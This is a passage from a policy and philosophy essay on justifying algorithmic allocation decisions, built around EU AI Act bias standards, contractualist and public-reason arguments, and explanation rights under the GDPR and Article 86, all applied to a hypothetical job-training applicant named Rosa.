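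The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes this as overestimating claimants' trust in AI, but respondents answered a narrower question about who should handle an application. In Britain, people slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI program was just as fast and accurate. Telling them that applicants could appeal to a human did not significantly change their preferences.

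In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants expected claimants to care more about speed and accuracy than claimants did. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise.

The gaps in the first two surveys are modest on a 100-point scale, but they are a good reason for a welfare office to ask claimants directly. The office should also let claimants raise their own concerns. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to having a program like Smart Check at all, which it couldn't have expressed by choosing between levels of speed and accuracy. But consulting the right people doesn't give them power over the decision, and the city was free to carry on after hearing the objection, which it did.

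### Leaving the detail to standards bodies

Governments can also ask specialists to agree on a common standard. The European Union did this with its AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that technical standards define how companies can achieve what the Act requires.

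Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards at the request of the European Commission. Companies may use them to show that they comply with the law, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, supports Article 10 of the Act, on data and how companies manage it. According to the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in the data that companies use to build or assess a system, and bias that results from the algorithm's design.

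Work on the standard began in November 2024. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC circulated a working draft in March 2026 and allowed five weeks for comments. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC used this period to propose more guidance on reducing bias. Napolitano says the draft opened for public comment in October, though DIN dates its English version to November. The standard was still a draft in early December 2026.

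A related standard on quality management is further ahead. It went through the same kind of public enquiry, which Smith describes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The participating countries had twelve weeks to vote and comment, and seventeen partner organisations, including ETUC and a network of equality bodies, could also comment. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and the EU's Official Journal cited the finished standard on 14 October 2026. At that pace, the bias standard would reach the same stage in autumn 2027.

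### Political questions in a technical document

There is a good case for letting experts write such a standard. Many of the questions are technical, such as how many people a test must include before a gap between two groups is meaningful. Experts can also notice when two requirements conflict, which the participants in *I think this is fair* had no way to check. A shared standard would limit the fairness shopping that worried Hinsch, and companies would know in advance what to test for. A committee can revise a technical document more easily than a parliament can amend a law. The process is also more open than a decision by one company's engineers, because outside organisations can read the draft and object to it.

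The objection is that some of the questions aren't technical. Suppose a standard allowed false positive rates to differ by up to ten percentage points between groups. Companies across Europe could then cite the standard to defend a nine-point gap, although no elected body had decided that nine points was acceptable. The participants in the credit study usually wanted gaps below 6%. Both limits depend on how much inequality people should have to put up with and what would have to be given up to reduce it, so neither follows from statistics. *Standardised bias?* treats legitimacy as one of the limits of standardisation, along with feasibility and fundamental rights.

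When an aim is as general as avoiding bias, most of the political disagreement is about the details. This weakens the defence that elected politicians passed the Act and set its aims, though defenders of the process can add that national bodies vote on the details. The chance to comment also helps some people more than others. A trade union confederation can pay someone to read a technical draft in five weeks, but few benefit claimants could.

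Elster's approach suggests looking for obstacles in the committee itself, such as members whose employers would profit from a lenient standard. Outsiders can look for these only if they know who took part and what each participant argued for. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness would make self-interest easier to detect, but it wouldn't give the committee authority to decide how much inequality is acceptable.

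The committee could avoid that decision by leaving it to companies. DIN says the draft covers bias that is unwanted according to the specifications set by a system's provider (the company that supplies it) and deployer (the organisation that uses it). If the final standard only held them to those specifications, a bank that never mentioned age could ignore a bias against young borrowers without breaching the standard. Napolitano argues that companies will keep considerable power over what counts as fair, because transparency and oversight are limited.

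Public bodies can also decide such questions case by case. Napolitano describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements was discriminatory, and how France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Neither had a finished European bias standard to apply, but they could examine what one system had done without deciding how large a gap to permit in every other system. But both rulings followed an investigation by Global Witness, a campaign group, and came after the system had already shown advertisements unequally to men and women.

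A technical committee could decide how to measure gaps and what companies must publish, while a parliament or a public regulator decides how large a gap to allow in lending, hiring or welfare. This would leave the most openly political choice to people whom voters can hold to account, at least indirectly. The committee would still have some political influence, because its choice of measure would affect which gaps the public saw. In the job-coaching experiment, the same decisions produced a gap of five points on one measure and 23 on another.

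## Justifying a decision to the person it affects

Suppose the employment agency has 100 training places for 500 applicants. Policy A ranks everyone by gain, while policy B reserves 30 of the places for people with the worst prospects. After months of argument, the agency's officials think the two policies are equally defensible, and its board adopts policy A by one vote.

Rosa is 54 and lost her job when a factory closed. The agency's program estimates that training would raise her chance of finding work within a year from 10% to 25%, a gain of 15 percentage points. Tom, who got the last place, would gain 20 points, from 45% to 65%. Under policy B, Rosa would have got one of the reserved places and Tom would have missed out.

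### What the agency can truthfully say

The agency can tell Rosa which facts it used, that it ranked everyone by estimated gain, and that she needed a gain of 20 points. It can't tell her that fairness required it to refuse her, or that Tom had a better claim, because its officials don't believe either. If she asks whether a fair agency could have given her a place, an honest official would say yes.

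Rosa would have got a place if her estimated gain had been larger. She would also have got one with the same file if the board had voted the other way. Organisations usually explain a refusal by pointing to what was missing from the person's file. If the agency does only this, Rosa may conclude her score is the only thing she can dispute.

The agency can also point out that it had 100 places under either policy, so a rule that admitted Rosa would have excluded someone else. That is a good reason not to expect a rule that excludes nobody, but it isn't a reason to exclude Rosa rather than someone else.

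### Whether Rosa could reasonably reject the policy

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to each alternative. Small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh one person's serious loss, so the agency can't answer Rosa just by pointing to the total number of jobs policy A produces.

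Rosa objects to policy A because she loses 15 points when she had only a 10% chance to begin with. Tom objects to policy B because he loses 20 points, although he began with a 45% chance. Scanlon allows a person's bad situation to strengthen an objection, but he gives no formula for how much. If the officials are right that the policies are equally defensible, the agency can truthfully tell Rosa that she can't reasonably reject policy A, because Tom's objection to policy B is just as strong. But Tom can't reasonably reject policy B either, so the test permits both policies.

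Rosa might propose drawing lots between people like her and people like Tom, so that each had an even chance. Contractualists disagree about whether having had a chance weakens the loser's objection. If it does, Rosa could reasonably reject policy A in favour of the draw.

A program might pay 100,000 benefit claimants a week sooner but wrongly cut off one of them, who loses her home. If we judge objections by the harm that happens, hers is far stronger than anyone's objection to waiting a week, and she can reject the program. If we instead discount objections by the chance of harm beforehand, each claimant can object only to a one in 100,000 risk, which many people would accept to get their money sooner.

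Scanlon at first thought that we shouldn't discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. Critics replied that this would forbid ordinary activities such as air travel and building work, which sooner or later kill someone and bring most other people only modest benefits. He later moved towards discounting, but that view is uncomfortable too, because we would have to tell the woman who lost her home that the program had been a good bet for her.

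Discounting gives the agency only a limited defense, because the applicants' files show that their chances differ. With 100 places for 500 people, an official could say that everyone had a 20% chance under either policy, so nobody had a reason to object beforehand. That figure is right only for someone who knows nothing about the applicants. Rosa's age and work record were already fixed when the board voted, and anyone who had run her file through policy A would have seen that she would not get a place. If 5% of people with prospects like hers get places under policy A and 30% under policy B, they had a reason to object before the vote.

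Some contractualists give a person's complaint less weight because harm was unlikely only when the harm depended on genuine chance, such as a lottery, and not when the decision-maker was ignorant of facts that were already settled. An agency choosing between two policies would have little excuse for such ignorance anyway if it could have tested both on last year's applicants and counted who lost out under each.

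### Reasons that people with different values can accept

The agency also needs to give Rosa reasons she can recognise as reasons. Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) takes an idea that Rawls and others developed for laws and applies it to automated decisions. People in a free society have different moral and religious views, so those with power over them should justify using it on grounds that all reasonable people can accept. Binns extends this to the evidence behind a system as well as its values, because people also disagree about what counts as good evidence.

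"A training budget should help people find work" meets this condition, since Rosa can accept it as a reason even if she thinks something else matters more. "Hard work is a religious duty, so we favour the hardest workers" doesn't meet it. The condition rules out some bad justifications, but it can't settle the choice between the agency's policies, because "people with the worst prospects should come first" is also a reason everyone can recognise.

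Rawls expected citizens who reason this way to keep disagreeing, and thought they should then vote. So the agency can better justify policy A to Rosa if a publicly accountable board chose it than if a software supplier made it the default setting.

In *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Schultz (2026) doubts that an algorithm can meet Rawls's standard at all. Rawls holds that justice requires us to treat people as free, and so as sources of valid claims. Schultz argues that treating people as predictable is incompatible with this, and that putting a human in charge is only for show if the human's sole justification is the program's output.

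Schultz's worry about prediction is too broad, because a teacher who expects a student to fail can still treat her as free by listening to what she says about it. The worry about humans who merely pass on a score is more serious. If an official can tell Rosa only that her gain was 15 points, she is no better off than if the program had sent her an automatic email. Schultz allows that the decision might still be fair if the official can offer independent reasons. In Rosa's case, the official would have to explain why the agency ranks people by gain and listen to her argument for ranking them differently.

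### What Rosa could do with an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) bases this right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", roughly people's ability to act on the rules they live under and to contest them. A man who doesn't know what the law is or why the police have arrested him can't appeal, and couldn't have avoided arrest by behaving differently. Vredenburgh argues that the interest matters in hierarchical institutions that people haven't chosen to join. It supports a right to causal explanations of how the rules led to a decision and normative explanations of what justifies those rules.

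A causal explanation could help Rosa find a mistake. If the agency tells her that it assumed she had no qualifications, she can send it her welding certificate, which might raise her estimated gain to 21 points. A normative explanation would help her if her file was already correct. She could learn why the board prefers to rank by gain, and then campaign for policy B. Of the accounts considered here, Vredenburgh's gives Rosa the most direct claim to hear why the agency chose its standard.

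Many technical explanations would give her neither kind of help. In an example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), a bank tells a refused borrower that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, or that he would have got the loan at 50. He can't become younger, although he might use the information to show that the bank discriminates by age. Górski adds that methods for explaining complex models often rely on approximations that don't always match the model. The agency could use a simpler program that it can explain exactly, but its estimates might then be less accurate, and some people would lose places as a result.

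Górski wants organisations to offer a justification instead, and compares them to courts. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the law, and an argument that leads from them to the verdict, but not to report which neurons fired. A justification would give Rosa something she could understand and answer. But a judge can justify a verdict by citing a statute without defending the statute, and the agency could likewise cite policy A to justify refusing Rosa, without defending the policy.

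According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how governing power works, and to challenge it if necessary. On this view, explanation is part of what makes power legitimate, and the agency must explain itself to the public as well as to applicants like Rosa.

Explanations to individuals aren't enough on their own. Every refused jobseeker could receive an accurate letter and still not learn that most of the people refused had poor prospects. The agency would have to publish figures to show that. Those figures can't replace the letters, because Rosa needs to see her own file to notice the missing certificate.

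### Judging Rosa by what happens to people like her

The agency estimated Rosa's gain from the records of similar people. Holm (2023) argues in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* that this is the wrong kind of evidence for deciding what somebody should get.

Holm starts with a well-known puzzle. A hundred prisoners are in a yard, and 99 of them kill a guard. Hank was one of the hundred, so there is a 99% chance that he is guilty, but most scholars think a court shouldn't convict him on that evidence. Yet we would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right only 95% of the time. If the eyewitness were wrong about Hank, we would look for an explanation, such as bad light, but we wouldn't look for one if Hank turned out to be the innocent prisoner, because one of the hundred had to be. Many philosophers conclude that statistics alone can make Hank's guilt very likely without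 justifying the belief that he is guilty.

Holm extends this to allocation in five steps:

1. Some property gives a person a claim to a benefit. For a loan, it might be that she would repay.
2. Whoever allocates the benefit must be justified in believing that the person has this property.
3. Purely statistical evidence can't justify that belief.
4. A decision-maker who has only such evidence from a program therefore can't meet the requirement.
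5. So nobody should allocate benefits on that evidence alone.

The second step relies on a comparison with blame that Holm takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Suppose someone steals your phone while only Jake and Barbara are in the room, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You still shouldn't blame Jake, even to a lesser degree than you would blame a known thief, because how much blame someone deserves depends on what he did, not on how likely he is to have done it.

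The main objection is that accuracy matters more. David Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on the philosophically better kind of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They expect you to choose the second. Holm replies that a procedure also needs the right kind of evidence to be legitimate, but finds it hard to accept that clinics should give up an accurate program that screens diabetics for eye disease. Holm therefore treats the argument as a reason against relying on statistics, but one that other reasons can outweigh, and asks organisations to say openly why they think the benefits justify using them.

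The comparison with blame doesn't fit Rosa's case well. The agency doesn't accuse her of anything by ranking her below Tom, and it doesn't have to believe that she wouldn't benefit. No one can be an eyewitness to whether she will find work next year, and even a caseworker who interviewed her would be guessing from what had happened to other people. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) also argue in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that the probabilities software produces are not always bare statistical evidence. For example, the agency's program would have evidence about Rosa herself if it used her results from a trial week on the course.

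Holm's argument also assumes that people already agree on which property gives someone a claim, and Rosa and the board disagree about that. Better evidence could show how much she would gain from training, but not whether the size of the gain should decide who gets a place.

The argument does give the agency a reason to be careful about what it tells her. The agency doesn't know whether she would benefit from training, so it shouldn't write that she wouldn't. It can write that training raised the chance of finding work by 15 percentage points among people with records like hers.

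### When equally accurate models disagree about one person

Rosa's result may also depend on which model the agency used. Suppose two models each classify 1,000 past applicants as likely or unlikely to benefit, and each makes 200 mistakes. If both misclassify the same 150 people, each also misclassifies 50 whom the other gets right, so the two models classify 100 people differently. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun (2020) called this predictive multiplicity, and found that models of nearly equal accuracy made conflicting predictions about whether many defendants would reoffend.

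A second model might have estimated Rosa's gain at 22 points, which would have given her a place under policy A. The agency can give her a reason for ranking people by gain, but it may have no reason for using one model instead of the other. The two estimates could differ because of something as trivial as the order in which the software read the files.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. They worry about many organisations making the same arbitrary decision, because some people are then rejected everywhere. Suppose Rosa applies to five training providers, and each provider's model has an even chance of refusing her. If the models err independently, the chance that all five refuse her is one in 32, or about 3%. If the providers all use the same model, the chance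 is 50%. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions so that the same people aren't rejected every time.

Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson (2024) argue that organisations should use some randomness whenever they rely on machine learning to allocate scarce resources. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2022) see an opportunity as well as a problem when many models are equally accurate, because an organisation can then pick one that does better by another standard, such as smaller gaps between groups.

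Black and colleagues' point makes the agency's choice of model harder to justify. If the agency could have found an equally accurate model that refused fewer people with poor prospects, it can't tell Rosa that it had to refuse her for the sake of accuracy. But it would need to justify to Tom its preference for that model, which would reopen the argument over policies A and B.

Drawing lots avoids this, and "you lost a fair draw" is a complete and truthful explanation. The agency could run ten models, give places to everyone who makes the top 100 in all ten, and draw lots for the remaining places among those who make it in only some. It should check those people's files before the draw, because a draw won't reveal a missing certificate.

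### Whether doubt about the standard defeats justification

Rosa could argue that if justice requires policy B, the agency wronged her, however carefully it deliberated. On this view, only the correct standard can justify a refusal. The view accounts for her loss, since the board's months of discussion don't help her find a job.

Whether she is right depends partly on what it means for two policies to be equally defensible. One may be correct though nobody can tell which, and the agency may then have wronged her without anyone being able to find out. Or justice may permit both, as Rawls thought it often does, and the board then made policy A the just one by properly adopting it. The officials may not know which is the case. If only the correct standard justifies a decision, they could then never honestly tell anyone, including Tom, that a decision was justified. That view is better suited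 to explaining why the agency might owe Rosa something later, if people come to agree that policy B was right.

The agency might reply that it took reasonable care. A doctor who prescribes the treatment the evidence supports has acted justifiably even if the patient reacts badly. Similarly, the agency could show that it consulted jobseekers, tested both policies and considered each fairly. This is a good defence against blame. But the doctor's patient took the risk for her own health, whereas Tom benefited from Rosa's loss. Taking care before the decision also doesn't settle what the agency should do when it learns more.

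A more convincing view is that care in choosing a standard justifies it provisionally, as long as the agency discloses the choice, allows appeals and remains willing to revise the standard. Disclosure would mean telling Rosa that the board chose policy A over policy B, and why. An ordinary appeal would help if the agency had misread her file. If the file was correct, she would lose any appeal limited to whether staff had applied policy A properly, so she also needs a way to challenge the policy itself.

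Suppose policies A and B would select 80 of the same people and differ about the other 20 places. The agency could publish the number of differing places each year and let refused jobseekers speak when the board reviews the policy. If the board then switched from policy A to policy B, it could offer places first to the 20 people policy B would have selected originally. They would still have spent a year without training, and some newer applicants would have to wait longer for a place.

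Almost anyone can invent a standard by which they would have won, so the agency can limit disclosure to alternative standards that it seriously considered and couldn't show to be worse. It may still get more complaints than an agency that discloses none, but some of those complaints will be justified.

Others would conclude that an agency with unresolved doubts shouldn't automate the decision at all. If caseworkers decided instead, some would favour people like Rosa and others people like Tom, so the same people wouldn't always lose. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's warning against relying on a program's output without further thought also supports this view.

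However, caseworkers would have the same doubts about the standard, and their preferences are harder to detect than a rule in a program. The agency could also program the system to fill half the places under each policy. Doubt about the standard is a strong reason against automation when a program makes the choice of standard harder to see, challenge or reverse, for example because a supplier keeps the rule secret, but a much weaker reason when the agency publishes the rule and can change it.

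### What European law requires

European law gives people some rights to an explanation. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, people can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A public agency would more likely rely on a law, which must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences.

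The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's scores so that she could check the result.

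The CJEU held that the woman affected by the decision had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't easily understand them. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

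The agency could meet much of this requirement by telling Rosa that it ranked people by estimated gain and that she needed 20 points. Ranking by gain is a principle that the agency applied to her data, so the agency should have to disclose it. If the agency had set different cut-offs for men and women to equalise their error rates, it would presumably have to disclose that too. It is less likely to have to disclose a fairness measure that engineers used only to test the program before launch, because nobody applied that measure to Rosa's data.

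Rosa's lawyer could argue that the agency must also explain why it chose policy A. The CJEU based the right to an explanation on people's need to understand a decision before they contest it, and Rosa can't properly contest policy A without knowing the reason for it. Górski also cites official guidelines under which organisations should explain why the data they use are relevant. But the judgment doesn't expressly require an organisation to explain why it preferred one fairness standard to another.

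Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes based on a program's output, so it can apply even if an official signs every refusal. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies to most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that control access to vocational training, so it probably covers Rosa's agency.

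Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation (EUR-Lex) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the delay covers three sections of Chapter III, not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But one of those sections contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An agency might therefore argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until those rules apply, and a court may have to decide.

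Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, interprets this in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) to mean that a person who can get an explanation under the GDPR must use that route. For loans, Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive replaces Article 86. Under the directive, a refused borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision.

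The main elements of Rosa's refusal surely include the ranking by gain, but Article 86 doesn't mention the alternatives an organisation rejected. BEUC wants explanations to cover a system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the result, and to give people enough information to recognise a breach of their rights. Even an agency that met those demands could probably avoid telling Rosa that it had considered a policy under which she would have got a place.
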